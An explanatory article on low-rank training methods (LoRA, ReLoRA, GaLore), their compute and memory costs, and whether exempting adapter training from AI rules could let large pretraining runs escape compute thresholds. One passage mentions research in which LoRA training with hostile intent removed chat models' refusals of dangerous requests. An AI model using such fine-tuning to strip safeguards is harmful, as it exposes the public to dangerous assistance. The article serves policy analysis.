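# Pretraining with low-rank updates (ReLoRA, GaLore) and the case for exempting adapter training from AI rules

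## How a model's weights are trained, and what adapters change

Low-rank training methods change a neural network through updates that take far fewer numbers to store than the network itself. The best known, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves an existing model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, alongside them. Developers use adapters mainly to fit a finished language model to a narrower job, such as coding or mathematics.

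Researchers also use low-rank methods to train models from scratch, a much bigger task than adapting existing ones. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) surveys both uses. The methods it describes for training from scratch include ReLoRA, which merges one adapter after another into the model, and GaLore, which keeps the full weights and compresses the gradients. This second use complicates AI regulation. Laws and proposed treaties tend to attach duties to large training runs, and a drafter who wants to exempt small projects may assume that adapters are always small, though that depends on what one measures.

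### Weights, gradients and the optimizer

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, which are tables of numbers. A layer of the network multiplies an incoming list of numbers, x, by a weight matrix, W, and passes the result, y = Wx, to the next layer after some simpler operations. GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has six such matrices in each layer. Engineers also call the weights parameters, and the two words are nearly interchangeable here.

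Training is the search for good values. The model receives a stretch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is a penalty that grows as the probability of the token that really came next shrinks. From the loss, the training software works out a gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step then moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

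new W = W − η × G

where G is the matrix of gradients and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. If a weight stands at 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the next value is 0.48. A training run repeats this many times over. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave most of their models 250,000 steps, each on about half a million tokens.

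In practice, few developers use the bare gradient step. Kingma and Ba (2014) proposed Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). With the default settings, each step combines 90% of the old m with 10% of the new gradient, and 99.9% of the old v with 0.1% of the new squared gradient. Adam then changes the weight by the learning rate times m/√v, after correcting both averages for starting at zero. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, while one whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts Adam among the most commonly used optimizers in deep learning.

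Adam's two averages make up the optimizer state, which adds two numbers for every parameter being trained. Li and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that ordinary fine-tuning takes about 16 gigabytes of memory per billion parameters, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion. At four bytes per number, the averages account for half of that. Low-rank methods are attractive mostly because they reduce this memory use, which is separate from the amount of arithmetic that training requires.

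Researchers often measure how well training has gone by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among 20 tokens, so lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave each one equal probability would have a perplexity of 50,257. The AI company Thinking Machines gives 0.69 as a typical loss for language-model datasets, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2. Perplexities are comparable only between models tested on the same text, split into tokens the same way. Small differences in perplexity correspond to even smaller differences in loss. For example, going from a perplexity of 20 to 21 adds only about 0.05 to the loss.

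Pretraining and fine-tuning both use the gradient step just described. Pretraining starts from random weights and runs over an enormous body of general text, while fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and usually runs over far less. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the leading models have more than a trillion parameters and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, while later training involves smaller datasets and narrower ranges of knowledge and behaviour. The two differ in starting point and quantity, but no computational operation is unique to fine-tuning.

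### Rank and the adapter

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. A small example makes this concrete:

```
 4    5    6
 8   10   12
12   15   18
```

The second row is twice the first and the third is three times the first, so the table has only one independent row, and its rank is 1. Multiplying the column (1, 2, 3) by the row (4, 5, 6) gives the whole table, so it can be stored as six numbers instead of nine. Changing the 18 in the corner to 19 raises the rank to 2, because the third row is no longer a multiple of the first. The altered table is the sum of two rank-1 matrices, the original and a table of zeros with a single 1 in the same corner. Adding low-rank matrices can therefore produce a matrix of higher rank, and pretraining with adapters depends on this.

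Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, suspected that the change a model needs in order to learn a new task has low rank, even though the weight matrices themselves do not. They therefore wrote each adapted matrix as

W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ is the original matrix, B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. The number of columns in B, equal to the number of rows in A, is the rank r of the adapter. W₀ stays frozen and training changes only A and B. B starts out as all zeros, so at the first step BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like its base. (Implementations also multiply BA by a constant, which makes no difference to the counting.) When training is over, the developer can keep the adapter as a separate file or compute W₀ + BA once and store the sum as an ordinary weight matrix. That is a merge, and the merged model runs at the same speed as any other. On GPT-3 the hunch held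 up strikingly well: an adapter of rank 1 or 2 could suffice where the full matrix had a rank of up to 12,288.

A matrix with m rows and n columns has m × n entries, while its adapter has r × (m + n), where r is the adapter's rank. For example, an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, a plausible size in a large model, has 67.1 million entries. A rank-128 adapter for that matrix has about 2.1 million, or 3.1% as many. Li and colleagues put the usual adapter at 1% to 2% of the model.

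The formula does not limit r, however. At rank 4,096, the adapter for this matrix would contain as many numbers as the matrix itself, and Hu and colleagues point out that as the rank increases, LoRA roughly converges on ordinary training of the whole model. The word "adapter" refers to how the trainable numbers are arranged and implies no limit on how many there are.

Adapters save a lot of memory at the low ranks people normally choose. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, since Adam no longer had to keep averages for the frozen weights. With rank 4 and adapters on only two kinds of matrix, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, making it about 10,000 times smaller. The computation did not shrink in anything like the same proportion.

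### What adapter training costs

The usual measure of the size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that it takes. For language models there is a simple approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rule comes from Kaplan and colleagues, and it remains in common use, for example in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). It has also found its way into regulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer it as one way to estimate training compute under the EU's AI Act. One of the worked examples there is a model of 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

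The six is the sum of three twos, and it matters a good deal for adapters where each of them comes from.

The first 2ND pays for the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. Every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token. After that the software has to work backwards from the loss, and here each matrix appears in two separate calculations. One produces the activation gradients, which tell how the loss depends on the layer's input x. The software needs these in order to carry the error signal down to the layer below, and to get them it multiplies by W again, in transposed form. That costs another 2ND. The other calculation combines the error signal with x to produce the weight gradients, the matrix G in the gradient step, and costs the last 2ND. (The rule leaves out the part of the attention mechanism whose cost grows with the length of the text.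 For most large models that part is small, though with very long texts it can be considerable.)

When the developer freezes W₀ and trains an adapter, the forward pass still goes through W₀, because the adapter only adds a correction to W₀'s output. The activation gradients also go through W₀, because the error signal must pass down through all the frozen matrices above an adapter before that adapter can get its own gradient. Only the weight gradient of W₀ drops out, because W₀ is not updated. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026), which is about training adapters on mobile phones, also states that freezing a matrix removes its parameter gradient and optimizer state, but not the matrix products that involve it. Those frozen products account for most of the computation on a phone's processor too.

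Thinking Machines turned this into a formula. For a square matrix of width n, full training takes 3n² multiply-adds per token, and LoRA with rank r takes 2n² + 6nr. The formula gives the following for the matrix of width 8,192 and the adapter of rank 128:

| Multiply-adds per token (millions) | Full training | Adapter, rank 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass through the matrix | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| Activation gradients | 67.1 | 67.1 |
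| Weight gradients | 67.1 | 0 |
| Forward and backward passes through A and B | 0 | 6.3 |
| Total | 201.3 | 140.5 |

The adapter run takes 70% as much arithmetic as the full run, though it trains only 3.1% as many numbers. As the rank falls, the share of arithmetic approaches two thirds but never goes below it. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark that estimated compute for its own experiments, reaches the same two-thirds ratio by treating LoRA's backward pass as taking as much compute as the forward pass, where in full training it takes twice as much. By the Thinking Machines formula, an adapter takes more arithmetic than training the matrix outright if its rank is above one sixth of the matrix's width, which here means a rank above about 1,365.

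Measured speeds fit this reasonably well. Hu and colleagues timed both kinds of training on GPT-3 and got 43.1 tokens per second from each processor with LoRA, against 32.5 with full fine-tuning. LoRA took about a quarter less time per token while training 10,000 times fewer parameters. Training time depends on more than the number of operations, so the measured ratio need not be exactly two thirds. For instance, developers who are short of memory often discard intermediate results and run the forward pass a second time to recover them. Full training then takes about 8ND operations and adapter training about 6ND, a ratio of three quarters. The European Commission tells providers that they need not count this recomputation, so the ratio under its method stays at two thirds.

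The practical danger for anyone drafting a rule is using the wrong value of N. In an adapter run, N is still the size of the whole model, including the frozen part. Using the adapter's size instead would put the example above at 3.1% of a full run when the true figure is 70%, an error of more than twentyfold. Training an adapter on the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter model over the same 3.3 trillion tokens would take at least 5 × 10²² FLOP. A low count of trainable parameters is good evidence that a run needs little memory and produces a small file, but it is no evidence that the run uses little compute.

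### The question an exemption raises

Adapter runs, then, usually take little compute because they are short. People train adapters on little data because narrow tasks need little, so a rule that treated the method as a sign of small scale would be relying on that habit. The case for lighter rules therefore depends on whether a developer could build a large model entirely within an exemption for adapter training.

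A single adapter would be a poor way to pretrain a model. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on datasets of the size typical for training after pretraining, provided that every layer has an adapter. Once the data exceed the adapter's capacity, LoRA falls behind: the loss keeps falling, but more slowly for the same amount of training. They also report general agreement that LoRA does worse in settings that resemble pretraining. But a developer can train several adapters in succession, and their ranks can add up, as they did in the small table above. In principle, 64 successive updates of rank 128 could change a matrix of width 8,192 in every direction it has. It takes experiments to find out whether this works in practice, and at what model size.

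It is still easy to see why people want to treat adapters lightly, partly because so many modified models are in circulation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) catalogued 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and traced how they descend from one another through fine-tuning, adapters, merging and compression. A single IBM model, granite-3.1, had 146 recorded descendants across five generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tracked downloads from the same site across successive rounds of modification. In the second round, parameter-efficient fine-tuning (the class of methods that includes LoRA) accounted for 5% of downloads, compared with 4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Requiring developers to notify a regulator of every such model would produce an enormous amount of paperwork and very little useful information.

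A hobbyist could also do most of these projects. Li and colleagues note that one person with a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card can now fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model, and they cite a project that used LoRA to improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9. Regulatory burdens designed for companies with data centers would end this kind of work.

It seems fair to presume that most adapters do no harm, but there is a known exception. Li and colleagues also cite research in which LoRA training done with hostile intent made chat models much less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The damage in that case comes from the choice of training data. Because a small training run can be enough, a legal duty triggered by the amount of compute would probably miss such an adapter even if the law had no exemption for adapters.

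The European Commission's guidelines already spare most adapter training, based on how much compute it uses. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, with the duties that follow, only if the modification significantly changes the model. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission expects few modifications to meet this test at present. Its rules for modifiers treat fine-tuning as one form of modification among others and don't mention adapters or LoRA. On that evidence, an exemption that names adapters is a hypothetical clause in a future law or treaty, and its effect would depend heavily on whether it limited the rank, the compute or nothing.

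## ReLoRA: a model built from merged adapters

In *ReLoRA*, Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023) tried to pretrain language models with a succession of adapters instead of a single one. Their largest model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, performed nearly as well as an ordinarily trained model of the same size. But all their best runs began with a stretch of ordinary training, and researchers who later left out this warm start got much weaker models.

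### The algorithm

The procedure goes as follows:

1. Start from random weights and train the whole model in the ordinary way for several thousand steps. This is the warm start.
2. Freeze the weight matrices in the attention layers (which relate tokens to one another) and in the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately), and attach an adapter to every one of them.
3. Train the adapters for a fixed number of steps, usually 2,000 to 5,000, with a learning rate 1.5 to 2 times the normal one.
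4. Merge each adapter into its frozen matrix.
5. Put a fresh adapter in the same place. Its B starts at zero as usual, so the model's predictions stay the same at this moment.
6. Set 99% of the optimizer state to zero and keep only the largest entries.
7. Drop the learning rate to zero, raise it again over 50 to 100 steps, and return to step 3.

Clearing the optimizer state keeps the new adapter from repeating the old one, because Adam's running averages still reflect the merged adapter's gradients and would push the new one in the same directions. But clearing them can also make the first steps too large, because Adam's correction for averages that start at zero has faded by this point in a run. If a parameter's next gradient is g, then with Adam's default settings its two averages go from zero to 0.1g and 0.001g². The first divided by the square root of the second is about 3.2, so the parameter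 would move about three times as far as usual. Starting the learning rate at zero after each restart makes these first steps harmless. Over a whole run, the learning rate follows a smoothly falling curve with a notch at every restart, which Lialin and colleagues call a jagged schedule.

Throughout the run, ReLoRA trains the adapters and also every weight in the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, and in the small normalization layers. After the last merge, the developer has an ordinary model and no adapter file.

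### How the ranks add up

If W₁ is a weight matrix at the end of the warm start and N adapters follow, the final matrix is

W = W₁ + s × (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_N A_N)

where s is the constant that scales each adapter's product. The rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks. With adapters of rank r, the total change since the warm start therefore has a rank of at most N × r.

The 1.3-billion-parameter model has a hidden size of 2,048, meaning that it represents each token as a list of 2,048 numbers between layers. Its weight matrices can have a rank of up to 2,048. Lialin and colleagues used adapters of rank 128, so changing such a matrix in every direction takes at least 16 adapters (2,048 / 128), and more if the directions they change overlap. For a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, each adapter trains 12.5% as many numbers as the matrix contains.

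The published runs used fewer adapters than that. For the models of up to 350 million parameters, Lialin and colleagues did a warm start of 5,000 steps and then trained three adapters for 5,000 steps each. Three adapters of rank 128 give a change of rank 384 at most, while the matrices of the 350-million model allow 1,024. Their best run at 1.3 billion parameters had about 20,000 steps left after the warm start. At the restart intervals they recommend, that is room for four to ten adapters and a total rank of 512 to 1,280. (The weight matrix itself has full rank all along, since a random matrix practically always does. The bound applies to what the adapters can change.)

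Lialin and colleagues checked the effect on the 350-million model by computing the singular values of the change in its weights between steps 5,000 and 20,000. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its independent directions, and the number above zero is the matrix's rank. After training with one adapter throughout, most were zero and a few were very large. With restarts, many more lay between 0.1 and 1.0, as they do after full training. This is good evidence that successive adapters find new directions. The resemblance to full training can only be partial, though, because with three adapters at least 640 of the 1,024 singular values must be zero, apart from rounding errors.

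The experiments give little support for the idea that more adapters, or bigger ones, would close the remaining gap. Lialin and colleagues tried merging adapters about every 100 steps while clearing the optimizer state only every few thousand. Over 20,000 steps that makes about 200 adapters, far more than the bound requires, but at 1.3 billion parameters the perplexity after 25,000 steps was 17.80, against 17.36 with the normal interval. Raising the rank from 128 to 512 lowered perplexity in another 1.3-billion-parameter run only from 19.16 to 19.00. In *SwitchLoRA*, Zhou, Wang and Xu (2024) restarted ReLoRA's adapters more often early in training, and the loss either diverged or fell slowly. A high possible rank is evidently not enough, and each adapter also needs time to learn something useful.

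### Results up to 1.3 billion parameters

Lialin and colleagues trained models of five sizes, similar in design to Meta's LLaMA models, on C4, a large collection of cleaned web text. They trained each model on at least as much text as a well-known scaling rule recommends for its size, without repeating any. The table gives the perplexities.

| | 60M | 130M | 250M | 350M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
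| Full training | 33.81 | 23.65 | 22.39 | 18.66 | 16.83 |
| ReLoRA with warm start | 34.46 | 25.04 | 22.48 | 19.32 | 17.27 |
| One adapter with warm start | 34.73 | 25.46 | 22.86 | 19.73 | 18.23 |
| One adapter, no warm start | 47.44 | 34.17 | 36.60 | 57.11 | not tested |
| Smaller model, fully trained | 36.52 | 27.30 | 25.43 | 23.65 | 21.73 |
| Training tokens (billions) | 1.2 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 23.1 |

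At 1.3 billion parameters, ReLoRA's final perplexity was 0.44 points higher than full training's, a difference of about 0.026 in the loss. A single adapter trained after the same warm start finished 1.40 points higher than full training, so the restarts closed about two thirds of the gap. The advantage of restarting grew from 0.56 points at 15,000 steps to 0.96 at 30,000.

Each of the smaller, fully trained models in the table has as many parameters in total as ReLoRA trains at one time. For the 1.3-billion model that number is 250 million, and a 250-million model trained on the same text reached only 21.73. ReLoRA therefore produces a model much closer to a 1.3-billion model than to a 250-million one.

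ReLoRA and full training produced similar results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, as well as on perplexity. Lialin and colleagues fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter models on GLUE. The model pretrained with ReLoRA scored 73.14 on average and the fully trained one 73.54, while a model with no pretraining scored 54.68.

The ReLoRA paper concludes that the method becomes more efficient as models grow and calls it a candidate for models with many billions of parameters. Its perplexity results don't clearly support this. From the smallest model to the largest, the perplexity gaps to full training are 0.65, 1.39, 0.09, 0.66 and 0.44 points, which show little trend, and the largest model also had a proportionally longer warm start than the others. The case for growing efficiency rests more on memory and speed.

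### Hours, memory and arithmetic

The 1.3-billion-parameter ReLoRA run took 86 hours on eight A100s (data-center GPUs), including the warm start. Full training on the same amount of text took 93.5 hours. Part of the speedup came from lower memory use. ReLoRA needed 22.3 gigabytes per GPU instead of 27.8, which let Lialin and colleagues process twice as many text sequences at a time. According to *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2025), the method saves memory on the optimizer state and the gradients. It saves none on the weights, since the frozen matrices have to stay in memory alongside the adapters.

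The adapter stage speeds up training more on cheaper hardware. On two RTX 3090s, which are consumer cards, it ran at 17.8 examples per second, compared with 8.8 for full training. On the A100s, it ran at 157, compared with 137. Lialin and colleagues attribute the difference to the speed of the cards' memory, which matters less when there are fewer trainable numbers to move.

ReLoRA does not always speed up training, however. *Approximations may be all you need* (2024), which two of ReLoRA's authors co-wrote at Amazon, found that ReLoRA slowed the training of a 350-million-parameter model on eight V100s, an older type of GPU. It processed 120 examples per second, compared with 141.5 for full training. At rank 256, a quarter of the model's width, the extra multiplications through A and B take more time than ReLoRA saves elsewhere. By the same analysis, ReLoRA is faster only when the rank is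 at most a sixteenth of the width and the GPU can take twice as many sequences at a time. The original 1.3-billion-parameter run met both conditions, with the rank at exactly a sixteenth.

The arithmetic of that run is easy to estimate. Full training of 1.3 billion parameters on 23.1 billion tokens takes

6 × 1.3 × 10⁹ × 23.1 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

ReLoRA's best run used ordinary training for 10,000 of its roughly 30,000 steps, which took about 0.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For the remaining steps, the Thinking Machines formula gives 79% of the compute of ordinary training on a square matrix of width 2,048 with an adapter of rank 128, and a little less on the feed-forward matrices, which are not square. Those steps add about 0.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, for a total of around 1.5 × 10²⁰, or 85% of what ordinary training would take for the whole run. The European Commission's worked example of a model with 3.8 billion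 parameters takes about 500 times as much compute, so the evidence for ReLoRA comes from runs that are very small by the standards of regulation.

The 15% is also not a real saving in compute once we account for the model's quality. Full training had already reached a perplexity of 17.00 after 20,000 steps, using about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. ReLoRA used more than that and finished at a worse perplexity of 17.27. A developer who is short of memory may still find the trade worthwhile, but one who wants to use less compute would do better to train normally and stop early.

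### What the warm start contributes

To see which parts of the recipe matter, Lialin and colleagues switched them on and off in the 130-million model:

| Restarts | Optimizer state cleared | Jagged schedule | Warm start | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | 34.17 |
| yes | no | no | no | 34.25 |
| yes | no | yes | no | 34.29 |
| yes | yes | no | no | diverged |
| yes | yes | yes | no | 29.77 |
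| no | no | no | yes | 25.46 |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 25.04 |

Restarts alone did no better than a single adapter, apparently because the old optimizer state led the new adapters to repeat what the first had learned. Clearing the state without lowering the learning rate ruined the run. Only the full combination brought the perplexity down to 29.77, still about six points above the 23.65 of full training.

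Adding the warm start reduced the perplexity from 29.77 to 25.04. A warm start followed by one adapter, with no restarts, gave 25.46, so for this model the warm start lowered perplexity far more than the restarts did.

The network's perplexity was 27.03 when the warm start ended, about a quarter of the way through training. That quarter of ordinary training produced a better model than a full run of merged adapters without a warm start. Over the remaining three quarters, the adapters improved perplexity by 2.0 points, a little over half the 3.4-point improvement that ordinary training would have made.

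The larger runs show the same pattern. Lialin and colleagues started 1.3-billion-parameter runs from checkpoints (saved copies of the model) at 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps, and the longest warm start gave the best result. At step 15,000, perplexity was 17.94 for a run with a 10,000-step warm start, 19.16 for the rank-128 run that switched to adapters after 5,000 steps, and 17.67 for full training. The two ReLoRA runs may have differed in other settings too, but the 1.2-point gap between them is much larger than the 0.16-point difference from quadrupling the rank.

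The beginning of training is hard to do with adapters, and Lialin and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They hypothesize that training is "locally low-rank", meaning that the weights change in very many directions over a long period, but a low-rank update can approximate the change well over a short enough stretch. They also cite earlier work in which training begins with high-rank changes and moves on to low-rank ones. If that is right, an adapter is a poor tool for the first few thousand steps and a tolerable one afterwards. The ablation is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it.

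*PreLoRA* (2025) describes a similar sequence for training image models. The method starts with full training, then trains the full model and the adapters together for a while, and finally freezes the full model.

Restarts help more after a short warm start. When Lialin and colleagues cut the warm start to 2,000 steps in a separate experiment, ReLoRA reached 23.64 and a single adapter 25.08, a wider margin than in most of their main runs. Restarts did not help with ordinary fine-tuning. On GLUE, ReLoRA scored slightly below plain LoRA with both tested sizes of T5, an existing model. A developer adapting a finished model to a small task therefore has little reason to use restarts.

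### Later tests without the warm start

The best-known outside test of ReLoRA comes from a competing method. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GaLore*, compared several ways of saving memory in pretraining, also on C4 and with nearly the same model designs. They ran ReLoRA without the warm start, which they considered the fair comparison because their own method does not use one. Their perplexities were as follows:

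| | 60M | 130M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 34.06 | 25.08 | 18.80 | 15.56 |
| ReLoRA, no warm start | 37.04 | 29.37 | 29.08 | 18.33 |
| One adapter, no warm start | 34.99 | 33.92 | 25.58 | 19.21 |
| Rank of the adapters | 128 | 256 | 256 | 512 |
| Training tokens (billions) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 13.1 |

ReLoRA was 2.77 points behind full training at 1 billion parameters and more than ten points behind at 350 million. The original recipe had been 0.44 points behind at 1.3 billion. The restarts did not help consistently, since a single adapter did better than ReLoRA at 60 million and 350 million parameters.

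Without the warm start, the 1-billion-parameter ReLoRA model reached 18.33, only slightly better than the 18.80 of a fully trained 350-million-parameter model. By the 6ND rule, training 1 billion parameters on 13.1 billion tokens takes about six times as much arithmetic as training 350 million on 6.4 billion, and adapters of rank 512, a quarter of the matrix's width, are too large to reduce that. A developer who trained with adapters from the first step would therefore have needed nearly six times the compute for a marginally better model. This rough estimate comes from a single table, and the ratio could be quite different at other sizes.

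Zhao and colleagues may not have got the best out of ReLoRA. They tuned the learning rate for every method and reported the best result, but they also remark that ReLoRA needs careful tuning of the merging interval and the resets. Unsuitable settings may partly explain its poor result at 350 million parameters, which was hardly better than its result at 130 million. Still, the ReLoRA paper itself reported a gap of six points with full training at 130 million without a warm start, more than Zhao and colleagues found at that size. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison of five low-rank methods, shares three of the ReLoRA paper's four authors. It also left out the warm start, and reported 29.99 for ReLoRA at 350 million, against 19.43 for full training.

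Some tables in this field copy results from earlier papers, so they don't count as independent confirmations. *Taming Momentum* (2026), for instance, lists ReLoRA at 37.04, 29.37, 29.08 and 18.33, the same figures that Zhao and colleagues reported. Shivagunde and colleagues complain that comparisons often reuse earlier results and that most rely on a single run.

In *Investigating ReLoRA*, Weiss, Africa and colleagues (2025) trained new, very small models with 11 million and 66 million parameters. Small language models tend to use only some of the directions available in their matrices, and the researchers wanted to see whether ReLoRA might correct this, since it keeps adding new ones. They used adapters of rank 16, restarted every 2,000 steps, and left out the warm start to isolate the adapters' effect. At 11 million parameters, ReLoRA and full training performed almost equally well. At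 66 million, ReLoRA did worse on loss, perplexity and, most of all, a test of English grammar.

The hoped-for correction did not happen either. Weiss and colleagues tracked the effective rank of the weights, which measures how evenly a matrix acts across its directions. It stayed roughly flat in the fully trained models and mostly declined under ReLoRA. The early updates were also badly conditioned, meaning they acted far more strongly in some directions than in others, which magnifies rounding errors.

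Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that they did only one run per model, tried one configuration, and may not have shown ReLoRA at its best because they omitted the warm start. Their adapters were also much smaller than those in the other tests. They trained each model on 41.9 billion tokens, which for the larger one is over 600 tokens per parameter, compared with 18 in the 1.3-billion-parameter run of Lialin and colleagues. A single adapter falls behind once the data exceed its capacity, so training on this much text may have particularly disadvantaged ReLoRA. The study provides little information about large models, but it adds to the evidence that merging adapters from a random start does not reproduce full training.

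### Why the warm start matters to a regulator

The recipe that produced a good 1.3-billion-parameter model began with ordinary pretraining from random weights for a third of its steps. Zhou and colleagues say ReLoRA still requires this share to stay accurate. A law that exempted only adapter training would count this warm start, which used about 0.6 × 10²⁰ of the run's 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 40%. If those proportions held at larger sizes, a developer could use about two and a half times as much compute as a threshold allowed without the warm start exceeding the threshold. That would be a serious gap, but a much smaller one than if the whole run were exempt.

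These proportions might not hold, however, because the method does not fix the warm start at a third. A developer who cared more about the exemption than about the model's quality could shorten the warm start and accept a worse model. The experiments suggest that the model would be much worse, but they covered only models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Lialin and colleagues left larger models for future work.

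How the remaining two thirds count would also depend on the exemption's wording. An exemption for any training that uses adapters would probably cover ReLoRA's second stage. One limited to training that keeps every original weight frozen would not, because the second stage still trains the embeddings and normalization layers in full, and each merge changes the frozen matrices.

A drafter would also have to decide whether the two stages count as one training run. With the code released with ReLoRA, the user runs them as separate jobs, first training a model normally and saving a checkpoint, then starting a second job that loads the checkpoint and trains adapters on it. An official who counted each job separately would find a modest pretraining run followed by adapter training on an existing model, and the second job would look much the same if the checkpoint had come from another developer.

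## GaLore: full weights trained through compressed gradients

GaLore, short for gradient low-rank projection, trains a model's full weights throughout and compresses only the gradients that go into the optimizer. It has no adapters to merge and needs no warm start. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and got almost the same perplexity as with ordinary training. Researchers at Meta later trained a model of that size on 25 times as much text, again with little difference. Both runs were larger than any of the ReLoRA runs described above. GaLore also raises a different legal problem, because it is a way of doing ordinary pretraining in less memory and a loosely worded exemption for low-rank methods could cover it by accident.

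### The algorithm step by step

Take a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is no larger than n. With Adam as the optimizer, GaLore works as follows:

1. Run the forward and backward passes as usual and compute the full gradient G, which has the same m × n shape as W.
2. Every T steps, compute the singular value decomposition (SVD) of G, which splits it into independent directions ordered by strength. Keep the r strongest column directions as a matrix P with m rows and r columns. At all other steps, reuse the old P.
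3. Compute R = PᵀG, where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped. R has only r rows and n columns.
4. Run Adam on R as if it were the gradient. Adam's two running averages and its output, N, are all the same size as R.
5. Multiply by P to get PN, which has the full m × n shape again.
6. Change the weights: new W = W − η × α × PN, where α is a constant that scales the step.

Suppose the nine numbers in the rank-1 table from the first section were a gradient that GaLore had to compress. P would be the column (1, 2, 3) scaled to length one, and PᵀG would be the three numbers 15.0, 18.7 and 22.4. Multiplying P by these numbers restores the whole table, and Adam needs averages for three numbers instead of nine. With a real gradient, the compression loses whatever lies outside the r chosen directions.

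If P stayed fixed, the weights could change only in those r directions. Refreshing P lets the changes add up to a higher rank, as successive adapters do in ReLoRA, but GaLore refreshes P far more often than ReLoRA replaces its adapters. Zhao and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter model for 100,000 steps and refreshed P every 200. That gave them 500 sets of directions, although four could in principle have covered the whole matrix. They report that any interval between 50 and 1,000 steps works about equally well.

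### What the method saves in memory

The number of values that each method keeps for one weight matrix follows from its parts. Ordinary training with Adam keeps the weights and two averages for each, or 3mn. LoRA keeps the frozen weights, the adapter and two averages for every number in the adapter, or mn + 3mr + 3nr. GaLore keeps the weights, P and two averages the size of R, or mn + mr + 2nr. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 1,024, the setting in the 7-billion-parameter run, this gives:

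| | Formula | Values stored (millions) | Share of full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training with Adam | 3mn | 50.3 | 100% |
| LoRA | mn + 3mr + 3nr | 41.9 | 83% |
| GaLore | mn + mr + 2nr | 29.4 | 58% |

The weights take 16.8 million values in every row. GaLore reduces the remaining values from 33.6 million to 12.6 million, a saving of 62.5%. The gap between GaLore and LoRA is this wide only because the rank is high. At rank 16, a more typical size for an adapter, each would store about 17 million values, including the weights.

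The formulas leave out the gradient, which GaLore has to compute in full. To avoid storing every layer's gradient at once, Zhao and colleagues updated each layer as soon as the backward pass reached it, then discarded its gradient. They also used 8-bit Adam, which stores each running average in one byte. With both measures, GaLore needed 22 gigabytes of memory to pretrain a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with at least 58 gigabytes for ordinary training. That fits on an RTX 4090, a consumer card with 24 gigabytes.

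Low-rank projection accounts for less of the memory saving than the headline figure suggests. The full package saved 24.5 gigabytes compared with plain 8-bit Adam, of which layer-by-layer updates contributed 13.5 and the projection 9.6. Layer-by-layer updates don't depend on low-rank projection, so a developer can use them in ordinary training too.

Fitting a model on one card also doesn't make it practical to train there. Zhao and colleagues used 64 A100s for the 7-billion-parameter run, which took about 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A consumer card sustaining 50 trillion operations per second would need more than six months to do the same run, and that speed is optimistic for the batches of at most 500 tokens that fit in its memory.

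### Why a small part of the gradient can be enough

For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is a column (the error signal) multiplied by a row (the layer's input), which gives a matrix of rank 1. The gradient for a batch is the sum of thousands of these matrices. If many tokens require similar corrections, a few directions account for most of the sum. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) cites several studies in which gradients stayed close to a low-rank subspace (the set of all combinations of a few directions), and this subspace changed slowly during training.

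Zhao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. They consider networks whose gradient has the form A − BWC, averaged over the batch, where A, B and C depend on the data. If A, B and C stay constant, gradient steps remove error quickly in directions where the loss is steep and slowly where it is shallow. Eventually, most of the remaining gradient lies in the shallowest directions, so its effective number of directions falls.

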